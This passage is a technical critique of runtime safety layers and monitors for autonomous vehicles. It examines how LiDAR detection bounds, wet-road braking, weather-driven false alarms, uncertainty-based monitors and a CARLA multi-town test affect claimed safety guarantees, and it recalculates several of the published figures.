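A proof also changes which variables are worth testing. In the original Perception Simplex test, Bansal and colleagues used one scenario, a vehicle standing in the car's path, but combined eight speeds with ten starting distances. This made sense because the formula includes speed and distance but not scenery. With three configurations and ten repetitions, the test had 2,400 runs. Below 17.71 m/s, the layer did as well against injected faults as a car that braked from the first moment.

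I think this defence is right about the geometry, but the tested software differs from the proof in two ways even on a dry, flat road.

The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road surface, but the working detector also groups points into objects and filters out noise. A filter that is too strict could remove a real obstacle. Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's cars, and it detected 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a true miss. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle in two. This result is encouraging, but many of the obstacles are the same vehicles in successive frames. If each recording is counted as one test, zero misses in 16 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 17%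 on the share of recordings with a miss.

The delay also differs. The 64 km/h limit assumes 0.01 seconds, but in the researchers' own timings, detecting obstacles took up to 0.038 seconds and handling the fault up to another 0.010, not counting the wait for sensor data. In the Synergistic Simplex test, the LiDAR supplied data only twice a second, so an obstacle could come within the guaranteed range just after one scan and remain unseen for half a second. Adding that half second to the delay in the earlier example lowers the safe speed from 64 to 52 km/h.

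### Moving traffic

The proof assumes all obstacles are static. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, so Bansal and colleagues argue that it suits highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, a vehicle crossing a junction or an oncoming car on a narrow rural road.

A car at the 64 km/h limit needs about 2.4 seconds to stop. An oncoming car at 36 km/h covers 24 metres in that time, so the safety layer would have to detect it from about 45 metres away instead of 21. A town with many crossroads, such as Town05, would therefore produce many hazards outside the guarantee, and a test without traffic can't show how the layer handles them.

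Highways fit the assumption better, but 64 km/h is slow for a highway. With the denser 64-laser LiDAR on Waymo's cars, the calculated minimum height stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres. The same formula then allows about 120 km/h. However, the sensor's range then sets the limit, so any loss of range in bad weather reduces the safe speed.

### LiDAR in rain and fog

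Synergistic Simplex assumes that no sensor fails. The detection bound makes the stricter assumption that every beam that hits a solid surface within range produces a recorded return. Bansal and colleagues state that rain, fog, dust and smoke can violate this assumption even when the LiDAR is working normally. Cold can also damage the sensor. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) mentions freezing and wear in rotating parts.

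Some loss of range is harmless for the car in the worked example. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites measurements by Kutila and colleagues in which fog and snowfall cut detection distance by 25%. That would reduce a 100-metre range to 75 metres, still far more than the 21 metres the car needs.

Missing points are a bigger problem, because the guarantee depends on particular beams returning. The same paper cites a simulation by Goodin and colleagues in which rain of 45 mm per hour removed 45% of the points and shortened the distance for recognising objects by about 30%. If the 21 metres shrank by 30%, the safe speed would fall to about 53 km/h. Even that speed wouldn't be guaranteed safe, since the proof can't be used to predict which beams the rain will block.

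Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that sensor range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. In dense fog, a 100-metre sensor would then have a range of one metre, and the car's safe speed would be about 13 km/h. The rule is probably too pessimistic, because it treats absorption and scattering in the air as the only limit on range, when the returning light also weakens as it spreads out. In *Reading the Fog*, Lee (2026) estimated a range of 17 to 19 metres from two recordings made by a real car in heavy fog.

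Lee's method estimates the distance at which the sensor first detects an object, and updates it with each new scan. A safety layer could use this estimate to adjust its speed limit. But the estimates were wrong by 2 metres on average, while the safety margin in the Perception Simplex example was 0.1 metres. A guarantee would need a limit on the largest error, not just the average.

Rain and fog also create points where there is no object. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* compares three LiDARs in rain. With one, false returns from the air became noticeable at 3 mm per hour and reached a relative frequency of more than 0.2 at 59 mm per hour. With another, the median never rose above about 0.0015 per beam. The same rain could cause constant false alarms with one sensor and few with another. A team could filter out the false points, but it would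 then rely more on the part of the detector that the proof doesn't cover.

Selecting fog in a simulator may not change the LiDAR data, so a team should check that it does before testing. *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024) describes adding a separate fog model to CARLA's LiDAR. With that model, a neural-network detector had a shorter range and reported vehicles and pedestrians that didn't exist.

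### Wrong lane estimates

Synergistic Simplex also assumes that the lane estimates are correct. Bansal and colleagues compare this with assuming that the brakes work, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger with or without the new link. They add that lane detection is a comparatively mature technology. They did not test it on worn or missing markings, on wet roads that reflect light, or at junctions where the markings stop.

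The comparison with brakes is only partly convincing. Suppose the driving model misses a parked car and also places the lane boundary a metre too far to one side. The lane error might be too brief to make the car drift. Perception Simplex would still brake, because it ignores lanes, but Synergistic Simplex might assign the parked car to the adjacent lane and only release the throttle.

The researchers' own equations include this case. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the chance that an unprotected car has an accident because of the missed obstacle, and f₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of an accident is

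- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer

With invented values of f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 1 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 10%, 55% and 100%. The researchers call the added risk marginal, but its size depends on f₃, which they did not measure. The extra term is also hard to reconcile with their statement that lane faults do "not introduce new failure modes".

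Both faults may also occur together more often than by chance, because TransFuser++ produces its lane estimates and obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Low sun or a wet lens could spoil both at once, even if neither output feeds into the other. The proof remains valid because it assumes correct lanes, but that assumption is most likely to fail in conditions where the driving model also misses obstacles.

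### Braking on wet roads and slopes

The last assumption is that the safety layer operates within its validity domain, which requires the car to be able to brake at the 7.5 m/s² assumed in the speed formula. *Design of Lightweight Driver-Assistance System for Safe Driving in Electric Vehicles* gives a friction coefficient of about 0.7 in normal weather and 0.4 on a wet road. Multiplying 0.4 by gravitational acceleration gives a maximum deceleration of about 3.9 m/s², roughly half the assumed value. A 10% descent reduces this by another 1 m/s².

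The table below recalculates the safe speed for such conditions, with a delay of 0.01 seconds throughout.

| Conditions | Deceleration | Guaranteed detection distance | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level | 7.5 m/s² | 21 m | 64 km/h |
| Dry, 10% descent | 6.5 m/s² | 21 m | 59 km/h |
| Wet, level | 3.9 m/s² | 21 m | 46 km/h |
| Wet, 10% descent | 2.9 m/s² | 21 m | 40 km/h |
| Wet, level, heavy fog | 3.9 m/s² | 17 m | 41 km/h |

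If the team kept the dry limit on a wet, level road, a car travelling at 64 km/h would detect the obstacle as promised and brake fully, but still hit it at about 44 km/h.

The same shower can leave one town with a much lower safe speed than another, because their roads and drains differ. *Estimation of Water Depth on Road Surfaces Using Accelerometric Signals* reports that friction falls exponentially as the water gets deeper, and falls further at higher speeds. *Predicting the water film depth* models that depth from the shape of the road and the capacity of its drains. A single "wet" setting would hide the difference between towns, and *Prediction of pavement water film depth and estimation of critical rainfall conditions* notes that road safety researchers disagree on what counts as wet.

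Slopes also affect detection. The 64 km/h limit assumes a constant gradient, and Bansal and colleagues derived a separate condition for roads whose gradient changes between the car and the obstacle. In a hilly town, a team would have to recalculate both the detection distance and the deceleration.

### What still needs measuring in a new town

The detection bound applies in a new town without new test drives, as long as the sensor and its mounting stay the same and the bound's conditions hold. Different buildings or road textures should not affect the bound for stationary obstacles above the chosen height. This is an advantage over a monitor trained on images of one town.

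The speed limit doesn't automatically apply in other conditions. The team has to measure how quickly the car decelerates on the steepest and wettest roads in its operating domain, and what share of LiDAR returns it still receives in the heaviest rain or fog it will drive in. The team also needs a way to detect, while the car is driving, that conditions have become worse than those it measured.

For Synergistic Simplex, the team must also measure how often lane errors put an obstacle in the wrong zone. If 59 independently chosen parked obstacles were all assigned to the correct zone, the formula for clean results would give an upper bound of 5% on that error rate. The sample should include worn markings and wet roads, and the team should record whether the driving model misses the obstacle at the same time.

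The team needs to take new measurements of false alarms in the town, because the bound only covers misses. Narrow streets with parked cars close to the lane could make the layer brake far more often than it did in the CARLA test. The team should also count how many of the town's hazards are stationary, since a perfect record on parked cars doesn't show that the layer can prevent a collision with a car that runs a red light.

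## Monitors in rain, fog and darkness

Bad weather changes almost every pixel a camera records, even on roads where nothing is wrong. A monitor trained on camera images from sunny weather may therefore raise an alarm in rain when the car is driving well, or fail to raise one when it is driving badly.

### Setting an alarm from sunny images

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an unfamiliarity monitor that other researchers were still using as a baseline five years later. Stocco and Calzana drove by hand around three tracks in Udacity's simulator and trained autoencoders to rebuild the sunny images that the car's cameras recorded. They measured the error as the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

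SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a skewed distribution for positive quantities, defined by two numbers, its shape and its rate. In the paper's example, the shape is 15 and the rate is 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, because only 1% of the fitted distribution lies above that value. An image with an error of 0.04 passes, and one with an error of 0.07 causes an alarm. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the last few errors so that a single odd image doesn't trigger the fallback.

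The 1% false alarm rate applies only to driving that looks like the sunny laps. Suppose steady rain makes every error 50% larger. Without the averaging, about 28% of images would then exceed the 0.065 threshold, and the alarm would be on for about 17 minutes in an hour of safe driving instead of 36 seconds. The team could restore the 1% rate in rain by raising the threshold by half, to about 0.098, but the monitor would then miss a strange sunny scene with an error of 0.08, which the old threshold would have caught.

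A monitor's false-alarm rate can also rise without any change in the weather. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor for a robot-control model was set to give 5% false alarms on validation data but gave 26.5% in testing.

### SelfOracle in injected weather

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle with three driving models that only had to stay on the track. Each model drove two laps of each track in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were normal sunny weather, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each of rain, snow and fog. The weather and light went from mild to extreme and back within a minute.

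The researchers ran the monitor on recorded images after the drives, so the test was open-loop and had no fallback. They divided the drives into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as timely if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for the autoencoder that caught the most failures at the 5% setting. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe windows in which the monitor raised an alarm.

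| | Set for 5% false alarms | Set for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted in time | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False-alarm rate in sunshine | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| False-alarm rate in injected weather | 11.9% | 5.2% |

According to the paper's results table, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures when set to a 5% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, and missed 44% when set to a 1% rate. The paper's introduction instead pairs the 77% with the 1% rate.

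The false-alarm rates in bad weather also understate how long the alarm was on. After each false alarm, the researchers left out the windows in which it continued, because the first alarm would already have triggered the fallback. An autoencoder that never raised an alarm had 16,242 safe windows in its results, but the autoencoder in the table had 11,827 at the 1% setting. If the missing 4,415 windows were all continued alarms, its alarm was on during about 31% of safe windows.

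SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as shortly before they happened. Stocco and Calzana warn that this may be because the tracks always contained a fairly high level of injected weather. A monitor that recognised bad weather rather than an approaching accident would produce the same pattern.

### When the car can handle the rain

In this test, the monitor had to detect weather as an anomaly. That makes sense for a car that has only driven in sunshine and should stop when it rains. If the team then retrains the driving model until it drives well in rain, and adds rain to the operating domain, the same camera images will get the same danger scores, but most of the alarms will be false.

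SelfOracle's results show a mild version of this, as the monitor looked worse with the driving model that coped better. The three driving models faced the same tracks and weather, but Chauffeur had only 121 counted failures, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. At the 5% setting, about a third of the alarms in bad weather preceded a failure for DAVE-2 and Epoch, but only a fifth did for Chauffeur.

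Unfamiliar conditions and dangerous ones overlap, but a monitor needs to get all four combinations right:

| | Driving model copes | Driving model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | Dry, sunny street: no alarm, correctly | Sunny bend that the car takes too wide: possible miss |
| Unfamiliar images | Rain that the car handles: false alarm | Snow that hides the lane: correct alarm |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions rather than whether they recognise unfamiliar inputs. In its experiments, the monitor best at spotting unfamiliar inputs was not necessarily the best at spotting errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a network usually gets some examples wrong even in its training data. Images that look alike can also lead to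 different outcomes. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), a study of aircraft taxiing, shows two similar-looking runway images, only one of which leads to a failure.

Unfamiliarity monitors are still in use, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason: neural networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. These monitors also don't need examples of failures, which nobody has for unforeseen conditions. But a team can't fix the false alarms in rain just by adding rainy images to the autoencoder's training data. Rain would then look normal, and the monitor might not raise an alarm when the driving model failed in it.

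### Measuring the driving model's uncertainty

A monitor can instead measure how uncertain the driving model is. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares SelfOracle with two ways of doing this. One is dropout, which runs the same network many times on an image, each time with some randomly chosen neurons switched off. The other is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points. Both use the spread of the steering angles as the danger score. The threshold again comes from a gamma distribution fitted to sunny driving.

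The test covered 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some happened in extreme weather and light, and some in milder rain, fog and snow. Others happened in sunshine, to driving models that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The table shows the miss rates, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure.

| Failures | SelfOracle | Dropout, 32 runs | Ensemble of 10 |
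|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Milder rain, fog and snow | 16% | 17% | 8% |
| Faulty driving models in sunshine | 43% | 5% | 5% |

SelfOracle performed worst on the failures in sunny weather, where the driving was dangerous even though the images were familiar. It missed 18% of these failures when predicting one second ahead and 59% when predicting three seconds ahead. This is probably because the view only becomes unusual once the car is already leaving its lane.

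The ensemble's advantage is large, but the test probably overstates it. Grewal and colleagues tried 63 dropout configurations and 30 ensembles, and picked the best ones and their thresholds from the same test results. The ensemble also seems to have consisted of well-trained networks that scored recordings of another model's driving. If so, the sunny test shows that good networks disagree when a faulty model drives badly, but not that the faulty model's own uncertainty rises before it fails.

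It is also unclear whether the ensemble would raise false alarms in harmless rain. The paper's methods section describes counting false alarms in sunny runs, but a later remark suggests that the researchers measured them in anomalous conditions. If the count came from sunny runs, an ensemble that raised an alarm in every shower could still have recorded no false alarms.

Later work casts doubt on whether a monitor needs access to the driving model's inner layers. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) trained monitors to predict when a planner's path would be badly wrong. A monitor that read the planner's inner layers reached an AUROC of 0.868, while one that used only the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

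### Two crash predictors in the same rain

A monitor trained on crashes learns to recognise danger directly, but it can still depend on the weather in its training images. In 2021, Nair, Shafaei and colleagues trained networks in CARLA to predict whether a proposed driving action would lead to a crash (*An Evaluation of “Crash Prediction Networks” (CPN) for Autonomous Driving Scenarios*). The 18,000 training images came from Towns 1, 3 and 4 in clear weather, and a third of them were from unsafe situations. The main test used Towns 2 and 5.

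The researchers then compared 3,000 clear images with 3,000 rainy ones. One network looked at the last ten frames, and another used a single frame with dropout. Their published precision, recall and accuracy fit a test set with 1,000 unsafe and 2,000 safe images, which gives these rates:

| Network | Weather | Miss rate | False-alarm rate (share of safe images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten frames | Clear | 25% | 5% |
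| Ten frames | Rain | 55% | 6% |
| One frame, with dropout | Clear | 43% | 8% |
| One frame, with dropout | Rain | 31% | 42% |

The same rain made one network miss most of the crashes and the other raise false alarms in almost half of the safe situations. A team that knew only that rain reduces accuracy would not know which error to expect. The single-frame network's average uncertainty rose in rain from 0.0163 to 0.0212, which was some warning that its predictions had become less reliable.

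The rates are less certain than they would be with 3,000 independent images, because neighbouring frames from one drive are nearly identical. The test also had only one rainy set and did not include a fallback.

### Learning which driving model to trust

A newer approach gives the monitor the weather as an input. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (2026), Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues equipped a simulated car in CARLA with up to 15 driving models. Their monitor estimates which model is safest in the current context and gives that model control. If even the safest model is too risky, the monitor switches to a slow fallback.

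The context consists of the weather and time of day, whether the car is at a junction, and the distance to the car ahead. CARLA's 14 combined weather and time presets, two road types and five distance bands make 140 contexts. A harder task adds five bands for the distance to a pedestrian, which makes 700. For each driving model, the monitor calculates a weighted sum s of the context's features and converts it into a probability:

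chance of breaking the safety rule = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The car must not leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps and, in the harder task, must not crash. Suppose that in heavy rain the monitor estimates a 30% risk of breaking this rule with driving model A and a 12% risk with B. It chooses B if the limit is 20%, but switches to the fallback if the limit is 10%, because both models exceed it. This design avoids SelfOracle's main problem because rain alone never causes an alarm.

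The system learns the weights by repeatedly simulating the combination of driving model and context whose estimate is most uncertain, recording whether the car broke the rule, and updating its estimates. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned monitor can fall short of the best monitor of this form, and the bound shrinks with more simulations.

In the main experiments, the monitor learned from 1,000 simulations and the researchers tested it in 500 more. The benefit depended on how the 15 driving models had been trained:

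- **Each trained for a different context, and tested in those contexts.** Averaging all the models' outputs broke the rule in more than half of the simulations on the easier task and almost 90% on the harder one. The contextual monitor raised the success rate by around 30% even without the fallback. When the researchers tolerated up to 30% unnecessary switches to the fallback, success reached at most 80% on the easier task and 70% on the harder one.
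- **The same models, tested in all contexts.** Every method broke the rule in more than half of the simulations. Choosing well among driving models doesn't help much if none of them can handle the conditions.
- **All trained on all contexts.** On the easier task, simple averaging was slightly better than the contextual monitor without its fallback, because there was little difference between the driving models to exploit.

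A monitor with a high success rate can also be too cautious. On the harder task, a neural-network monitor trained on randomly chosen simulations eventually became safer than the standard one. But by then about 47% of its switches or decisions counted as false positives, while the standard monitor still had none.

The harder task has 700 × 15 = 10,500 combinations of context and driving model, so 1,000 simulations can cover fewer than a tenth of them. The monitor has to estimate the rest from its formula. If each feature enters the sum separately, rain adds the same amount to s with or without a pedestrian ahead, so the monitor can't learn that a driving model is dangerous only when rain and a pedestrian are both present. The researchers note that a neural network could first combine the features, which might solve this.

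The monitor also received the weather preset as an input, so the test doesn't show whether it could recognise rain from sensor data. The fallback used CARLA's built-in lane following, which works equally well in a storm because it doesn't use the camera, but a storm may impair a real fallback.

### Driving errors in daylight and at night

A monitor's task also changes because driving models make different mistakes in different weather. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent driving models on 100 CARLA routes with roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians, or people hidden behind vehicles and buildings. LEAD uses cameras, LiDAR and radar, while SimLingo uses only cameras. The table shows the number of routes on which each model ran a red light or hit a fixed part of the scene.

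| Weather setting | Routes | Red lights: LEAD | Red lights: SimLingo | Fixed-scene collisions: LEAD | Fixed-scene collisions: SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 34 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Foggy dusk | 33 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Stormy night | 33 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 16 |

Seven of the nine cases with a red-light violation occurred on clear days, so an unfamiliarity monitor trained on clear images would probably not have raised an alarm in them. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the models have difficulty determining when a visible light requires them to stop. But nine cases is a small sample, and some violations may have occurred at the same traffic light because both models drove the same routes. Getting stuck before a junction may also have kept cars from running red lights in bad weather. LEAD got stuck most often at foggy dusk, on 39% of routes.

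SimLingo hit fixed parts of the scene on 18% of routes on clear days and 48% on stormy nights. If the routes are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01 for this difference. LEAD showed no such increase, plausibly because it has LiDAR and radar, but the two models also differ in design and training.

The route counts add up to exactly 100, which suggests that each route had only one weather setting. The stormy-night routes may therefore have been harder for reasons unrelated to the storm, such as narrower roadworks. Comparing LEAD with SimLingo within one weather setting is fairer, because both drove the same routes.

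### Crossing weather with hazards and driving models

To separate these influences, a team has to cross them, which means testing every weather setting with every type of hazard and every driving model. Suppose a monitor has these miss rates with one driving model:

| Hazard | Clear day | Stormy night |
|---|---|---|
| Car about to run a red light | 10% | 10% |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 5% | 40% |

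The monitor misses two hazards in five on pedestrian routes at night. A team would not discover this if it tested pedestrians only by day and used only red-light routes at night. It would see miss rates of 5% and 10%, find that red-light detection is no worse at night, and might reasonably conclude that the monitor works in the dark.

The test design should account for the driving model because it determines how much time the monitor has. In one Safe2Drive scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD hit the child 1.20 seconds after the child became visible, at 21 km/h. SimLingo approached faster and hit the child after 0.65 seconds, at 36 km/h. A monitor that needs one second to detect the child and brake could help with LEAD but would be too late with SimLingo.

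Three weather settings, three hazard types and two driving models already make 18 combinations. The comparison is most precise if the team uses the same routes in each weather setting, with the hazard in the same place. Each weather setting also needs routes without hazards, or the team can't tell whether the monitor detects danger or just the rain.

### Why one rain setting is not enough

Even a fully crossed test only covers the weather settings in it. The severity of the weather also affects the results, and not always in the expected direction. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm that compares a driving model's output for a clear image with its output for the same image with fog added. From light to heavy fog, the miss rate rose from 23.5% to 40%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2% of safe samples. This alarm couldn't work in a real car, which has no clear copy of a foggy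 scene, but the results show how much error rates can change within one type of weather.

In the test by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle missed 5% of failures in extreme weather and 16% in milder weather. This is probably because extreme weather makes images look strange long before the car fails, while moderate rain can cause a failure without raising the monitor's score much. A team that tests a monitor only in extreme weather therefore can't assume it will do at least as well in milder weather.

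Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a monitor may recognise a stopped car correctly but too late. Low sun can blind the camera when the car drives towards it but not when the car drives away, so the test needs routes in both directions. Combined settings such as "stormy night" are realistic, but testers can't tell from them whether the rain or the darkness caused a failure.

After rain, the air is clear but the road is still wet. The camera images may look almost normal, so an unfamiliarity monitor may give no warning that the car needs more distance to stop.

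## A monitor tested across eight towns

*Causal Scene Narration with Runtime Safety Supervision for Vision-Language-Action Driving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer in CARLA on 16 routes in eight towns, by day and night and in rain and fog. This is a far broader test than ten routes in Town05, but the monitor never raised an alarm in the runs where the researchers kept a log of alarms.

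The study is mainly about the text that a driving model receives. The model, LMDrive, uses a language model to turn camera images, LiDAR data and written instructions into a planned path. Its standard instructions are separate fragments, such as one to turn left and another to watch out for pedestrians. Li and colleagues replaced them with causal scene narration, which links the fragments, as in an instruction to turn left but first yield to a pedestrian crossing 5 metres away. As a control, they tried "flat text", which gives the same facts without linking words such as "but", "before" and "because".

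### How the monitor checks a turn

The safety layer is another Simplex design, with a simple controller as its fallback. At each time step, the monitor compares LMDrive's planned path with the navigation command. If the command is to turn left or right, the last point of the path must lie more than 20 degrees to that side of the car's heading. The monitor makes this check only before the car enters a junction, because a correct path looks almost straight from a car that is already turning.

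A second condition detects a stuck car. The monitor raises an alarm if the car applies more than 20% throttle but does not exceed 0.1 metres per second within 1.5 seconds.

After an alarm, CARLA's built-in traffic controller takes over for at least one second. It drives 40% slower, keeps 5 metres behind the car ahead and does not change lanes. It has access to the map and the exact position of every road user, so it is a better fallback than a real car could have.

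When there is no alarm, LMDrive stays in control, but the layer still limits its commands. Steering in CARLA runs from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). At every time step, the layer keeps steering between −0.8 and 0.8 and caps the throttle at 0.9.

### Scores on the 16 routes

Four routes were in clear daylight, four at night, five in rain and three in dense fog. The researchers drove each of the 16 routes five times with each configuration. They used LMDrive's original weights and a second set they fine-tuned on ranked driving actions from Town01. The table gives average driving scores with 95% intervals. The infraction score is the penalty factor in the driving score, so 1.0 means no infractions.

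| Configuration | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 32.5 ± 3.0 | 48.3% | 0.729 |
| + causal narration | 42.7 ± 2.7 | 56.5% | 0.787 |
| + flat text | 38.7 ± 1.4 | 48.7% | 0.828 |
| + safety layer | 34.1 ± 2.3 | 45.5% | 0.785 |
| Fine-tuned weights | 32.5 ± 3.3 | 44.9% | 0.754 |
| + causal narration | 40.5 ± 3.8 | 51.9% | 0.789 |
| + flat text | 39.4 ± 2.7 | 49.0% | 0.823 |
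| + safety layer | 33.2 ± 1.4 | 44.5% | 0.787 |
| + causal narration and safety layer | 35.7 ± 1.4 | 48.6% | 0.754 |

With the standard instructions, the safety layer made little difference to the driving score. With causal narration, it lowered the score by 4.7 points, more than half of the gain from narration.

### Harm without an alarm

To find out why, Li and colleagues logged the monitor's alarms in 96 runs, covering three of the five repetitions of the last two configurations in the table. Neither condition was triggered, so the traffic controller never took over in these runs and the fallback cannot explain the loss.

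The researchers blame the layer's limits on steering and throttle. With standard instructions, LMDrive plans cautious paths that rarely need much steering. With causal narration, it receives information about hazards earlier and steers more sharply to avoid them, sometimes beyond 0.8. The layer then reduces the steering, and the car may not move far enough to avoid the hazard. For example, suppose a car needs full steering to move 2 metres sideways around a stopped van. With a fifth less steering, it moves only about 1.6 metres in the same distance and hits the van.

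This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not run the layer without its limits to test it, and they don't report how often the layer cut a command. A command above 0.8 is close to full lock, which a car would hardly need for a lane change at normal speed.

The loss is less certain than Li and colleagues suggest. They treat two results as different when their intervals don't overlap, but the intervals here, 36.7 to 44.2 without the layer and 34.4 to 37.1 with it, overlap slightly. The intervals are also too narrow, because they come from resampling only five repetitions. For flat text with the original weights, the paper gives a standard deviation of 1.88 points, so a standard t-interval would be ± 2.3 instead of ± 1.4. Applying the same correction to the other configurations gives a 95% interval for the loss of about −1 to 11 points.

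Another experiment in the paper shows that a difference of a few points in the score can be hard to interpret. The narration normally used exact positions and speeds from the simulator. When the researchers added random errors to these, the average score rose from 42.3 to between 45.1 and 46.0. They suggest that underestimated distances made the car more cautious, but they could not confirm this.

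Even if the size of the loss is uncertain, a safety layer can clearly do harm without raising an alarm. Shortening a steering command is also an intervention, but a team that counted interventions from the alarm log would have recorded none. To find them, the team has to compare every command before and after it passes through the layer.

The same study also shows that too many alarms can make driving worse. A different monitor braked hard whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. With the fine-tuned weights and standard instructions, it reduced the driving score from 32.5 to 22.0. The car kept stopping and restarting until CARLA ended the route as blocked. The infraction score also worsened, falling from 0.754 to 0.658.

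### What zero alarms leave unknown

A monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, but it misses every real hazard it faces. Li and colleagues did not count the cases in which LMDrive planned a path in the wrong direction. The monitor missed any that occurred before junctions, but if there were none, the test cannot measure its miss rate.

In the two logged configurations, LMDrive completed less than half of its routes on average, so many runs must have gone wrong. Yet the monitor never detected the car going in the wrong direction or getting stuck.

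The lack of alarms is surprising because the direction rule, taken literally, is very strict. A car told to turn left but still driving straight towards the junction would break it. Perhaps the planner gave turn commands only at the junction, where the monitor doesn't check them, or the software differed from the published rule. A team could test the monitor by giving it a path to the right and a command to turn left. If it raises no alarm, the fault is in the monitor rather than a lack of hazards.

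The log gives an upper bound on how often the monitor raises alarms. If the 96 runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with an alarm would be 3%. But the runs repeated 16 routes, and if each route counts only once, the bound is 17%.

With the layer added to the original weights, the infraction score rose from 0.729 to 0.785. An earlier version of the paper took such improvements as evidence that these driving models need a monitor that understands the navigation command. But the log shows that the monitor never triggered, so it can't have prevented any infractions. The limits on steering and throttle may have helped, or the improvement may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap.

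### Routes that disagree

With the original weights, causal narration scored 4.0 points more than flat text on average, but it won on five routes, tied (a difference of less than half a point) on four and lost on seven. To produce that average, the gains on the five winning routes must have averaged at least 13 points. With the fine-tuned weights, causal narration won on five routes, tied on six and lost on five, with an average gain of 1.1 points.

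The 4.0-point gain is better supported for the 16 tested routes than for other roads. Li and colleagues resampled repetitions of those routes and found a gain in 98.6% of the samples. They also compared the two texts route by route, which is closer to what a team needs to know about other roads. That comparison gave a 95% interval of −3.9 to 13.4 points, which includes zero.

The wider interval implies that the gain varied between routes with a standard deviation of about 18 points, close to the 20 points assumed in the variance formula for the single-town tests. If the standard deviation between towns is 6 points, that formula gives a standard error for the average effect of 5.4 points with 16 routes in eight towns, compared with 8.7 points with ten routes in one town. Even in the broader test, an effect of 4.7 points is smaller than one standard error.

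Two routes per town are also too few to measure reliably how well the layer works in any single town. The standard error of a town's average is 20/√2, or about 14 points, so two towns would have to differ by about 40 points before a team could be reasonably sure that the layer works better in one than in the other.

The effects of town and weather are also hard to separate because each route seems to have had only one weather setting, as in Safe2Drive. The paper's example scenes include heavy rain in Town03 and dense fog in Town07. If the layer did badly on a foggy route in Town07, the cause could be the fog, the narrow rural roads or something particular to that route.

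An average over towns can hide differences between them. The fine-tuned weights had the same average score as the original weights, and the researchers suggest that gains in Town01 offset losses in the other seven towns. That would fit the training data, which came only from Town01, but the paper gives no scores by town to confirm it.

### What changes from town to town

For the direction-conflict monitor, the most important difference between the towns is their intersections. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2019) gives 11 intersections on 2.9 km of road for CARLA's Town 1 and 8 on 1.4 km for Town 2. Town 2 has about 50% more intersections per kilometre, so a monitor that checks turns has more chances to be right or wrong over the same distance.

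The shape of the junctions also affects the monitor. Li and colleagues chose the 20-degree threshold to suit typical CARLA intersections. If a route planner treats a gentle motorway exit as a right turn, the correct path may never reach 20 degrees, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. At a roundabout in right-hand traffic, a car commanded to turn left must first steer right.

Roads with more lanes allow mistakes that the monitor doesn't check for. Towns 1 and 2 have one lane in each direction, so a path to the left usually leads into the correct road and lane. On a road with three lanes, a path can point left but start from the wrong lane or cut across another car, and the direction check would pass it either way.

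The fallback leaves less time to react at higher speeds. On a street where cars drive at 30 km/h, a 40% reduction slows the car to 18 km/h, and it takes one second to cover a gap of 5 metres. At 90 km/h, the same reduction slows the car to 54 km/h, and it covers that gap in a third of a second. The car would also be much slower than the traffic behind it.

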